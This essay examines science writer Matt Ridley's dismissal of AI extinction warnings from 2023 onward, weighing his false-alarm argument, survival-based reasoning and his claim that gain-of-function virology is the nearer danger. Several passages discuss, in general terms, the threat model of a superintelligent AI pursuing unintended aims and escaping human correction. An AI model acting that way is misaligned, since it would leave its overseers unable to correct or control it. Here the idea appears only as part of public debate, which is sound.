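# Matt Ridley on artificial intelligence and the extinction warnings of 2023

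## What Ridley has written and said about AI

Matt Ridley (born 1958) is a British science writer who has argued for more than a decade that people worry too much about artificial intelligence. He trained as a zoologist at Oxford, researched evolution there, and then joined *The Economist*, where he was science editor, Washington correspondent and American editor, according to the host who introduced his lecture at the US National Institutes of Health. His early books, including *The Red Queen* (1993) and *Genome* (1999), are about evolution and genetics. *The Rational Optimist* (2010), about economics, made him known for the view that trade and the exchange of ideas have kept making people richer and can continue to. He sat in the House of Lords from 2013 to 2021. The guest biography for the Beauty At Work podcast episode *The Evolution of Beauty and the Beauty of Innovation with Matt Ridley*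 lists the Lords' select committee on artificial intelligence among his posts there. That committee reported in April 2018, so he was hearing evidence on AI well before most of the public had used it.

Most of Ridley's books rest on the idea that progress comes from unplanned trial and error by a great many people. The summary of *How Innovation Works, With Matt Ridley* (2020), a Hoover Institution interview about his book of that name, describes innovation as an "incremental, bottom-up, fortuitous process". A distrust of regulation follows fairly directly, and Ridley has said that he usually thinks regulation does innovation more harm than good. Many of the people who raised the alarm about AI in 2023 wanted a halt to development, enforced by governments if necessary, which is the sort of remedy he is disposed to dislike.

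### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model.

By 2023, AI-risk writers, the researchers and authors who argue that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, had been making their case for years, mostly to one another. They worried mainly about superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argued that we might be unable to stop such a system if its goals conflicted with ours. They call this an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In 2023, two short public texts and then a summit of governments put the idea on front pages.

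The first text was the pause letter, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the field's best-known academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They called on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system stronger than GPT-4, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory paused. Besides raising the risk of extinction, the signatories asked whether it was wise to let machines spread propaganda, to automate all the jobs, and to risk "loss of control of our civilization".

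Peter Franklin pointed out on the website ConservativeHome that the letter contradicted Michelle Donelan, the British cabinet minister responsible for technology policy, who had told readers of *The Sun* that AI "is not something we should fear".

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It proposed no policy, which made it easier to sign than the pause letter. The list of names was in one way more striking, since it included the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had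 left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, signed too. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a US Senate committee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

The British government had earlier offered reassurance, but on 1 and 2 November 2023 it held the Bletchley summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there, agreeing that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

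Ridley responded in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI* (2023), published in the 25 November issue of *The Spectator*, a conservative weekly. He wrote that the world was in a "moral panic" about AI and that the summit had "essentially focused on how to make us safe from Hal", the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is only half right, because the Bletchley agenda covered misuse by people as well as loss of control. The governments that signed the declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields that especially concerned them, and Ridley himself expects the nearer danger to come from biotechnology.

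### The record before and after

Ridley had written about AI before the November column, but about a different fear. Between 2014 and 2018, he wrote at least three columns for *The Times* on whether automation would leave people without work.

His website reproduces these columns without dates. *It's a good thing we don't all have to dig the fields by hand* mentions Crimea and the missing Malaysian airliner as current news, which suggests March 2014, and a repost of the column (2014) on a New Zealand blog is dated 31 March. *It will be no different from the automation of farms or factories* is probably from 2015 or later, because it quotes Martin Ford's book *Rise of the Robots*, which the economist Robin Hanson (2015) reviewed in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* for the April 2015 issue of the magazine *Reason*. Another blog copied the third column, *History shows that technology augments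 more than displaces*, under its newspaper headline, *No need to fear the rise of the machines* (2018), with the date 1 January 2018, when the Lords committee was still sitting.

In the 2014 column, Ridley wrote that on a visit to Silicon Valley he had heard people talk about the "singularity", which he explained as the moment when computers become so good at improving themselves "that the process accelerates to infinity". Such self-improvement is a standard step in the argument for existential risk, but the worry Ridley reported hearing, and answered, was mass unemployment. *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge's survey of scientists and writers on machines that think, discussed where machine intelligence would come from and did not address its dangers. Descriptions of Ridley as a long-standing critic of AI fears are therefore accurate for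 fears about jobs. His earliest known published comments on extinction are a few sentences in a November 2023 column that was mainly about viruses.

Ridley said much more about AI the following year, when the historian Andrew Roberts interviewed him on 16 September 2024 for the Hoover Institution's *Lord Matt Ridley Gives Us Reasons to Be Cheerful* (2024). Roberts asked whether automation and AI had changed his view that innovation keeps raising living standards. Ridley replied that he was optimistic about what people could achieve by 2050 but increasingly pessimistic about how much of it they would prevent. He saw too much regulation, hostility to new things, and cronyism that keeps newcomers out of markets as bigger obstacles than AI.

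Then he volunteered a worry of his own. Chatbots sometimes make things up, and he was "spooked" by what might happen to the inventions afterwards. A model states a falsehood, the falsehood gets into the next model's training data, and that model repeats it as fact. Over several rounds, he thought, this could amount to "a sort of compound runaway misinformation machine". His example was an image generator that had produced pictures of black Nazis, which later systems might find on the internet and treat as evidence that such people existed. He attributed the pictures to Microsoft, but they came from Google's Gemini, in February 2024. The mechanism is real but less automatic than he made it sound, since a false answer in a private chat does not affect later models unless somebody publishes it or the company trains on its users' conversations. Ridley presented it only as a possibility, and doubted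 it would happen. This is the one place in the record where he describes step by step how AI might go wrong, and the trouble comes from AI systems taking in one another's errors. That fits awkwardly with his later claim that a large population of AIs will keep its members in check.

In the same conversation, he told Roberts that he had been "too starry eyed about social media". Early critics had predicted that the internet would make people solitary. When the opposite seemed to happen, he concluded that contact with strangers would help everyone see other points of view. He now believed that social media had made political division worse over the previous 15 years.

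Ridley had breakfast in London with Stephen McBride, probably in February 2025, judging by the news they discussed. McBride co-founded the Rational Optimist Society, which takes its name from Ridley's book and counts Ridley as its honorary founder. His notes on the breakfast appeared in the society's *Weekly Diary*. Asked whether AI was overrated or underrated, Ridley called it overrated for the next five years and underrated for the next 15. He expects AI to change the world more than most people think, at least by about 2040, so his calm about it must rest on something other than doubts about how capable the systems will become.

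He also told McBride that he agreed with "almost every word" of a speech that JD Vance, the US vice-president, had just given in Paris. Speaking at a successor to the Bletchley summit, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Ridley wrote about AI for *The Spectator* again in November 2025. His most recent argument concerns what specialists call a multipolar scenario, a future with many powerful AIs, none of which dominates the rest. The main sources for this argument are other people's accounts. One is McBride's undated notice in *New Podcast* for an interview with Ridley about preventing an "AI apocalypse". The episode is missing from Play Podcasts' *Rational Optimist Podcast* listing for the year up to 4 February 2026, so it probably came out later.

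The other account is of a talk in London at the conference of the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship (ARC), an international gathering of mostly conservative politicians, writers and business people. ARC gives the dates of its 2026 meeting as 23 to 25 June. The Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley* is an admiring article by a writer from another publication, Quantum Zeitgeist, who attended the talk. It contains a few direct quotations, and the writer draws on Ridley's books for much of the rest. At one point the writer develops an idea about arms races that the panel, in the writer's words, "had no time to spell out". The quotations are therefore safer evidence of Ridley's view than the writer's argument.

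| Date | Where | What he said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | *Times* column | Of all the bad things that might happen, productive robots are "the least of our worries" |
| 2015 | Edge essay | Machine intelligence will matter most in networks, not in single machines |
| 2015 or later | *Times* column | Robots will no more cause mass unemployment than threshing machines did |
| 1 January 2018 | *Times* column | AI will assist people more than it replaces them |
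| 25 November 2023 | *Spectator* column | The alarm is a "moral panic"; risky virus research is the nearer danger |
| 16 September 2024 | Hoover Institution interview | AI falsehoods may feed on themselves, but overregulation is the bigger worry |
| About February 2025 | Rational Optimist Society diary | Overrated for five years, underrated for 15 |
| 15 November 2025 | *Spectator* piece | A return to the subject, two years after the virology column |
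| Undated, probably 2026 | Rational Optimist Society podcast | "Use an AI to catch an AI" |
| June 2026 | Talk at the ARC conference | There will be many AIs in competition: "It's not it. It's them" |

### The missing months

The table has a gap between March and October 2023, when newspapers were full of the pause letter and the extinction statement but Ridley wrote no known column about either. A search for a *Telegraph* column by him on AI from that year found nothing. When he wrote in November, he brought up the Bletchley summit and Altman's words to Congress but mentioned neither the letter nor the statement.

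He was publishing in those months. The Spectator's *Matt Ridley* page lists his pieces for the magazine, including some that appear to date from that summer on the excitement over a supposed room-temperature superconductor, a song festival in Latvia, and the Chinese scientists whose laboratory he links to the origin of Covid. The origin of Covid was his main preoccupation at the time, and he had published a book on it, *Viral*, with the biologist Alina Chan in 2021.

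Ridley may have discussed the warnings elsewhere, since lists of his articles are incomplete. The Spectator Australia's *Matt Ridley* page, for example, jumps from June 2024 back to 11 November 2023 and so omits the virology column. *The Times* or his own website may hold something relevant from 2023, and he may well have talked about the letter on a podcast or a stage. On the available evidence, though, he used "moral panic" to describe the year's warnings as a whole. There is no known response from him to the specific request for a six-month pause, or to the signatories' decision to put AI in the same sentence as pandemics, the danger he takes most seriously.

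## The argument that earlier technology scares proved false

When Ridley called the alarm about AI a "moral panic", he was applying an argument he had made about many other things. He had argued that people have warned of disaster with each wave of technology, and that the disasters did not come or were much milder than predicted. On this view, the next warning deserves little weight until someone shows what makes it different.

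Ridley's *Times* column on robots is mostly a history of such warnings. In 1830 the followers of "Captain Swing" smashed threshing machines because they thought the machines took their work. In 1949 Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of cybernetics, expected computerised factories to bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". In 1964 a panel that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted that machines would produce almost without limit, with little human labour. Ridley called this a "hoary old myth". Farming once employed more than 90 per cent of people and now employs a few per cent, yet a record share of the population was in work when he wrote. Workers who produce more can buy more of other people's labour, which creates new kinds of job. People also took some of the gain as free time. The average British man worked 149,700 hours over his lifetime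 in 1856 and 88,000 in 1981, although he was living much longer.

In the January 2018 column, Ridley gave a second reason for calm. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky expected computers to gradually replace people, while Wiener and the computer scientist JCR Licklider expected a "symbiosis", in which each would depend on the other as fig trees and fig wasps do. Ridley thought Licklider had been right about computers and would be right about AI, and he called his own smartphone "my symbiont, not my nemesis".

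Ridley therefore presents Wiener as wrong in one column and right in the other. His description of the 1964 panel also changes. In 2018 he called it a presidential committee set up by Lyndon Johnson, but the words he quotes come from a private group that wrote to Johnson. The commission that Johnson did appoint reported in 1966 and was much calmer about automation, which would have suited Ridley's argument better.

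In the *Spectator* piece *Beware pseudoscience*, Ridley (2019) extended the pattern from jobs to scares in general. He quoted the American journalist H.L. Mencken, who thought politicians kept the public alarmed with "an endless series of hobgoblins, all of them imaginary", and listed scares about nuclear power, acid rain, the ozone layer, mad cow disease, nanotechnology, genetically modified crops and the millennium bug. The list does not include AI, and none of these three pieces is about human extinction.

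Ridley had briefly addressed the danger from AI in 2010, when Bill Gates reviewed *The Rational Optimist* for the *Wall Street Journal*. *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates*, a forum post, quotes the review. Gates wrote that some people would add super-intelligent computers to the problems Ridley had left out, and that his own list would include bioterrorism or a pandemic. In *Matt Ridley on Where Progress Comes From*, Ridley (2010) answered that Gates might be right to worry about super-intelligent computers and pandemics, but that he had "yet to be persuaded that either is more than a small risk". He seems not to have returned to the subject until November 2023, when he argued that the danger from AI fit the pattern of earlier false alarms.

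### How his forecasts have done

In 2018 Ridley gave driverless cars as an example of how hard it would be to replace people completely. Even on motorways, he wrote, the move from a heavily assisted driver to a "computer chauffeur" was "massively problematic", because the driver might suddenly have to take over. He imagined someone who has not driven for months, dozing at 70 miles an hour on the M6 when a snowstorm blinds the sensors and the car announces that it is giving back control. He compared this to the 2009 Air France crash over the Atlantic, when pilots used to the autopilot suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. In *America thinks Britain is finished* (The Spectator, 2025), he described his first ride in a Waymo driverless taxi, which he got used to trusting in about ten seconds.

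The two pieces are partly compatible. Waymo does not hand the driving to its passengers, so it avoids the problem that worried Ridley. But he had offered that problem as evidence that computers would assist drivers, not replace them, and a computer had replaced the driver of the taxi he rode in. We can't judge Waymo's safety from his ride. He adds that a Waymo ran over a cat in San Francisco later the same day.

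On work as a whole, the evidence to late 2026 supports Ridley more. The writer Benjamin Todd, who is more bullish about AI than most forecasters, finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Workers were using AI for about 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected but still a small share. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, marks as missed the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This is decent evidence against sudden mass unemployment but much weaker evidence for symbiosis, because national totals do not separate the workers AI helps from those it displaces, and with AI used for under 6 per cent of tasks, neither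 effect would show up clearly.

### From jobs to extinction

Even if Ridley is right about jobs, his reasoning may not apply to extinction. In *The Rational Optimist* he argued that gloomy forecasts fail because people make them "on the assumption of no technological change". This fits the old warnings about food and oil quite well, since forecasters projected rising demand against a fixed supply and inventors then raised the supply. It fits warnings about superintelligence badly, because people fear the invention itself, and more invention brings it sooner. Inventors may also come up with defences, but that claim about AI would need its own evidence.

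In his robots column, Ridley imagined a world where machines do everything anyone could want, and asked "so what?" He thought people would spend their time enjoying the results, and gave the joking example of ordering Hal to fly him to Mars and rewrite Shakespeare as rap on the way. Ridley assumed that Hal would obey. AI-risk writers doubt that assumption, and two centuries of employment figures have no bearing on it. Wiener had raised the same doubt in *Science* in 1960, when he warned that we might set a machine going, be unable to interfere with it in time, and find that we had given it the wrong purpose.

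Other writers have applied the false-alarm argument directly to warnings of extinction. The science journalist Ronald Bailey used it against the pause letter in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). He recalled that Bertrand Russell in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and that the geologist Colin Campbell in 2002 expected oil production to peak around 2022, with human extinction among the possible results.

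Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) is the best recent version of this argument. He argues that these scares share a life cycle. Intellectuals describe something that really would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then go from saying it is possible in principle to saying it will happen soon, on assumptions they cannot justify. When the apocalypse hasn't arrived after 20 or 30 years, the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

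His most telling case comes from the 1930s, when Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. That war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation but right about the war and the bombing, so the case is not very reassuring. Landau-Taylor himself does not conclude that AI is safe. He accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and says each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

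Ridley himself has taken a warning seriously despite earlier false alarms, though it was about Covid rather than AI. In *Coronavirus is the wolf on the loose*, published in early March 2020, he described himself as an "obsessive and serial debunker of false alarms". He listed more of them than he had in 2019, including the population explosion, peak oil, nuclear winter and falling sperm counts. Perhaps his best example was mad cow disease, which killed 177 people after some experts had predicted hundreds of thousands of deaths. But he argued that the coronavirus was a real threat, because plagues had killed on a huge scale before, new viruses are often more dangerous than familiar ones, and this one was spreading fast and could kill about 1 per cent of the people it infected. The blogger Thersites (2020) used Ridley's own argument against him, complaining that even the "normally calm and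 sane" Ridley was succumbing to alarmism. By 2024 Covid had killed at least seven million people, according to spiked's *The lab-leak cover-up is damaging science* (2024).

In Ridley's 2020 column, Mencken's hobgoblins were "most of them imaginary", whereas the year before they had been "all of them imaginary". The change matters because if some hobgoblins may be real, each new one has to be examined. Ridley examined Covid and changed his mind about pandemics, one of the two dangers he had called small in 2010. The pandemic does not prove his estimate wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen. He is not known to have asked the same questions about the other danger, AI, in any column. He could fairly say that AI fails the first of them, because plagues have a long record of killing people and superintelligence has none.

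Both lists also include the ozone layer, but that danger receded after governments restricted the chemicals responsible and manufacturers replaced them, as Palladium mentions. Ridley anticipates this objection for the millennium bug, pointing out that countries that did nothing about it were still fine, but he cannot say the same about ozone.

Scott Alexander, an AI-risk writer, makes a broader objection on his blog Astral Codex Ten, without addressing Ridley. He argues that a list of false alarms proves little unless you also count the real dangers that people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and show that the false alarms are more common. He doubts that anyone has done this or could do it. He admits that his own side does something similar when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to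 produce one.

### Reasoning from survival

Another objection is that anyone alive to look back would see a history without human extinction, whether the risk had been high or low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that leave no observers.

This objection is weaker than it looks. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) points out that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had other evidence. He imagines an Earth where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation and any eruption kills everyone. Somebody born after many generations should conclude that eruptions are very rare, because such long survival would be extremely unlikely if they were common. The same reasoning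 applies to a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row.

So survival is some evidence, but how much depends on the number of trials. Ridley's two lists contain about 20 alarms. Most were never about extinction, but suppose, generously, that each carried the same independent chance *p* of killing everyone. The probability of surviving all 20 is (1 − *p*)^20. If *p* were one half, this would be about one in a million, so we can safely say that such alarms are not usually right. If *p* were 5 per cent, we would survive all 20 more than a third of the time, and if it were 1 per cent, about four times in five. By the usual statistical standard, surviving 20 alarms rules out only a risk above roughly 14 per cent per alarm. Thomas adds that we have little evidence about catastrophes that would come from a new technology, as this one would.

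### Who has to prove what

The philosopher Huw Price considered twice in 2023, before Ridley's column appeared, whether a risk somewhere below 14 per cent is low enough to ignore. He was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". His first response, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), written in July with the historian Matthew Connelly, starts from the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, and courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the side whose mistakes would do more harm bears the greater burden of proof. With AI, that is the side saying there is nothing to worry about, and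 Price and Connelly thought it absurd to suggest that anyone had yet proved it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), the October version, is by Price alone and is more explicit about this. Price grants that there are major figures on both sides, but says the burden of proof still falls unevenly. An expert who dismisses the danger has to estimate realistically the chance of being wrong, and then ask whether that chance is small enough. Both versions take their standard from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the species. It is crude because the figure is a rate per flight and nobody knows what would count as one flight of AI, but it gives a sense of scale. On the arithmetic above, it would take about 30 million false alarms in a row to show that the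 risk from the next one was below that level.

Ridley's side can reasonably reply that if no number of false alarms could count against a new warning, we would have to pay attention to every catastrophe that somebody can imagine, including the self-replicating nanomachines and particle accelerator accidents that Landau-Taylor mentions. We need some way to sort these, and an obvious place to start is how similar warnings turned out. Attention is also limited, and Ridley wrote in 2020 that crying wolf over so many issues had helped to leave the world unprepared for Covid.

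Price would reply that we should sort warnings by the expertise of the people giving them, and that many leading AI researchers are worried. This helps, although well-credentialed people also backed several of the earlier scares. Price sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously enough to investigate it, but a moratorium would need a further argument. We should probably use the track record of past scares to decide how sceptical to be before we look at a particular case. Ridley used it that way with Covid, and when he wrote "moral panic" in 2023, he was mostly describing his initial scepticism.

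### Forecasts of AI progress

Landau-Taylor thinks AI warnings are weakest where they say "soon", but recent evidence goes against him. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. Company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had also solved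 hundreds of other important problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called such progress "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025.

This weakens the idea that people who warn about AI must be exaggerating how fast it is advancing. It also counts against Ridley's view, in early 2025, that AI was overrated for the next five years, at least if he meant what the systems can do. If he meant their effect on the economy, his view has held up so far.

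But Todd scored forecasts of capability and did not test any forecast of catastrophe. An AI that solves mathematical problems decades earlier than forecast may still do what its makers ask. To support a forecast of extinction, AI-risk writers also have to show that such systems would pursue aims nobody intended, and that people would fail to correct them in time. Faster progress makes that failure more likely, because it leaves less time to find mistakes, but it is very weak evidence that the systems would pursue unintended aims.

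## The argument that virus research is the nearer danger

In the *Spectator* column of 25 November 2023, Ridley argued that governments were worrying about the wrong technology, a reason for putting AI aside that did not depend on past false alarms. He called AI going rogue a "still fairly remote risk" and the threat from research on viruses "far more immediate". He was referring to gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between people.

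His main evidence was Covid, which he thought had probably started in a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first cases appeared. Even if the virus did not come from the laboratory, he argued, it could have. He also argued that the danger had grown since Covid, because hostile governments and criminals would have noticed how easily a virus could cripple the world economy. The international summit was nevertheless about AI rather than virus research.

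The column supports "more immediate" better than it supports the headline, which calls virology a "far greater threat", because a nearer danger can still be smaller. Covid's seven million or so recorded deaths are a little under 0.1 per cent of humanity, so an AI disaster that killed everyone would kill more than a thousand times as many people. If we count only expected deaths, another pandemic on that scale would have to be over a thousand times as likely as the AI disaster to be the greater threat. It might be, and a laboratory could release something much worse than Covid, but Ridley does not attempt the comparison. He also does not explain why he thinks the risk from AI is remote, or whether "remote" means improbable or a long way off. If he meant a long way off, the unexpectedly fast progress in AI since 2023 is evidence against him.

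Ridley's evidence that bad actors have taken notice is thin. For North Korea, Iran and Russia, he offers only an imaginary research proposal to their leaders. For criminals, he points to a secret laboratory in the small town of Reedley, California, which a council officer found after spotting a garden hose leading into a warehouse. Citing a congressional committee, he reports that it held a thousand genetically engineered mice, samples of viruses including HIV and dengue, and a freezer labelled "ebola". But the man who ran it was charged with selling misbranded Covid tests, and nothing in Ridley's account suggests that anyone there was trying to make a virus more dangerous. The case shows that a private laboratory can go unnoticed, but not that criminals have taken up gain-of-function research.

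### Summits and rules

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the British government, mentions misuse and biotechnology, which Ridley left out of his remark about Hal, as well as privacy, bias and deceptive content. The governments at the summit promised to share research and develop safety tests, but they did not restrict anything. They recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which fits Ridley's own views.

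Ridley's claim that there is "almost no debate about regulating high-risk virology" is wrong, though it would be closer to the truth about regulation itself. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, traces the American debate to January 2012, when 39 scientists announced a pause in experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The White House stopped funding a class of such experiments in 2014, and the government resumed funding in December 2017 under a new review system. In January 2023, ten months before Ridley's column, the government's own advisory board called the definitions in that system "too narrow". In seven and a half years under the system, officials sent only four projects for department-level review. They had three modified and declined to fund the fourth.

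Ridley was right about private laboratories. The Congressional Research Service, in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), found that federal policy generally did not cover privately funded research, except through a programme that controls who may hold certain dangerous agents.

American policy has since moved a long way towards his position. The Biden administration wrote stricter rules in May 2024, but President Trump replaced them by executive order a day before they were due to take effect. He promised new rules within 120 days, but they came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and lets them fund borderline work only after an independent body has reviewed it.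 It does not stop privately funded research, because that would require a new law.

The same policy lets scientists use computers to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), officials will set up a group to monitor AI in biology but have not forbidden its use. So in the research it funds, the American government now restricts the virology that worried Ridley more tightly than the AI that might assist it, the reverse of the imbalance he complained about in 2023.

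### The exception he makes

Ridley usually distrusts regulation, and he admits in the column that he is in "a strange position" because he wants more of it for gain-of-function research, where he says the risk is "genuine". His example of the harm that rules can do is golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. He estimates it could have saved half a million lives a year if Greenpeace had not pushed governments to hold it back with rules.

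Ridley therefore accepts that regulation is justified when a danger is real enough. He disagrees with AI-risk writers about how real the danger from AI is, and his general case against regulation cannot settle that. In the column, he gives several paragraphs of evidence that viruses are a real danger, but no evidence that AI isn't one.

Ridley has a further reason for treating the two differently, which is how much would be lost by banning each. In his March 2026 lecture at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), he said that dangerous gain-of-function experiments have a relatively small potential benefit and a relatively large risk. Stopping them would affect a small part of virology, while stopping the most capable AI systems would mean giving up much more, at least for someone who expects as much from AI as he does. He could therefore accept that the risk from AI is real and still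 consistently oppose a pause. This would be a weaker objection to measures that give up less, such as requiring companies to let outsiders test their models.

### Whether Covid began in a laboratory

Ridley has become more confident about the origin of Covid. In 2023 he wrote that it "probably" started in a laboratory, and at the NIH he said "almost certainly". His case rests largely on coincidences. The outbreak began in Wuhan, where scientists did the most research on this family of bat viruses, about a thousand miles from the caves where the closest known relatives live. The virus has a feature that helps it infect human cells and that nobody has found in other members of its family. In 2018 a group that included the Wuhan laboratory asked for money to insert such features into bat viruses. In September 2019 the laboratory took its virus database offline.

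In the column, he also stated as fact that three of the Wuhan scientists fell ill. At the NIH, he said he could not verify this, that one of the three had denied it, and that it was not a strong part of his argument.

Most scientists who have reviewed the question think an animal origin is more likely than a leak. The WHO (2025) published the findings of 27 independent experts, who concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests a "zoonotic spillover", meaning that the virus passed from animals to people. China had not given them early genetic sequences or information about work and safety conditions at the Wuhan laboratories, and the WHO's director-general said that every hypothesis, including a leak, must remain open. In February 2026, 23 of the experts restated their view in *Nature*. Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026) wrote in *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed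 evidence supports an animal origin, but that nobody can be certain without more data.

One of the main pieces of evidence for a market origin is a 2024 analysis in *Cell*, which Michigan Public's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026) summarises. The analysis traced the virus, and wild animals that could catch it, to the same part of a Wuhan market. Ridley replies that this is circular, since Chinese investigators took more samples in that part of the market and looked for early patients among people who had visited it or lived nearby. He also points out that nobody has found an animal that had the virus before people did. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) records that he had already dismissed the WHO group's report as an "all but useless" addition to the literature.

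American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA favour a laboratory origin, while others lean towards a natural one. According to HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low*, the CIA reached its view in January 2025 with "low confidence" after re-examining old information, and it still considers both origins plausible. ODNI, which oversees the agencies, went further in *Press Releases 2026* (2026), describing research at Wuhan as "now widely viewed" as the source of a leak. But Neergaard and Swenson (2026), in *Fauci’s diary shows he thought Covid could be man-made*, reported for the Associated Press in July that there was no new scientific information in favour of a leak.

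"Probably" was a defensible reading of this evidence in 2023, although most relevant experts did not share it. "Almost certainly" is too strong. Ridley told his NIH audience that no direct epidemiological evidence could definitively separate the two explanations. A record of a 2019 Wuhan experiment on a virus 98 to 99 per cent similar to the one that causes Covid would settle the matter, he said, but he did not know whether anyone would ever find one.

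Ridley's ranking of dangers depends a good deal on whether Covid came from a laboratory or a market. In *Is another pandemic really inevitable?*, he argued that another new virus is unlikely to sweep the world as Covid did, partly because people have less and less contact with wild animals. He made "one special exception" for viruses trained in a laboratory to infect human cells. If Covid came from a market, it is evidence against that forecast, and natural outbreaks deserve much of the attention he wants for laboratories. He would also lose his example of gain-of-function research killing millions. He would still have a case, because laboratories have certainly leaked. His examples include SARS infections of researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and a worldwide flu outbreak in 1977 that he traces to an inadequately weakened vaccine virus.

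### Worrying about both

A person can worry about both AI and virus research. The extinction statement listed AI alongside pandemics six months before Ridley's column. Ridley opens the column with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling an interviewer that he wanted more global coordination to prevent another synthetic pathogen from causing a pandemic. A few lines later, Ridley quotes Altman's warning to Congress about AI but doesn't remark that Altman held both views.

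*Why we're scared of AI and not scared enough of bio risks*, an article from April 2023, makes the same complaint as Ridley, though its writer had argued for years that powerful AI might end civilisation. The writer was mystified that research to make pathogens more powerful met with "a big collective shrug". On this view, virology may even be the easier problem, since only a few laboratories do the dangerous work, while many companies build AI. The article appeared seven months before Ridley's column, and it shows that someone can accept everything he says about virology and still be alarmed about AI.

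The two dangers may also be connected. In June 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined biologists and security experts in asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They warned that AI might erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons from people who would use them. Even if Covid was natural, the part of Ridley's case about hostile states and criminals would still hold, and AI might help them.

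Tests of what AI models know give some support to the warning. The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere published in 2025, has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Specialists usually learn this from practice rather than books. Expert virologists got about 22 per cent of the questions in their own fields right, and the best AI models got about 45 per cent right.

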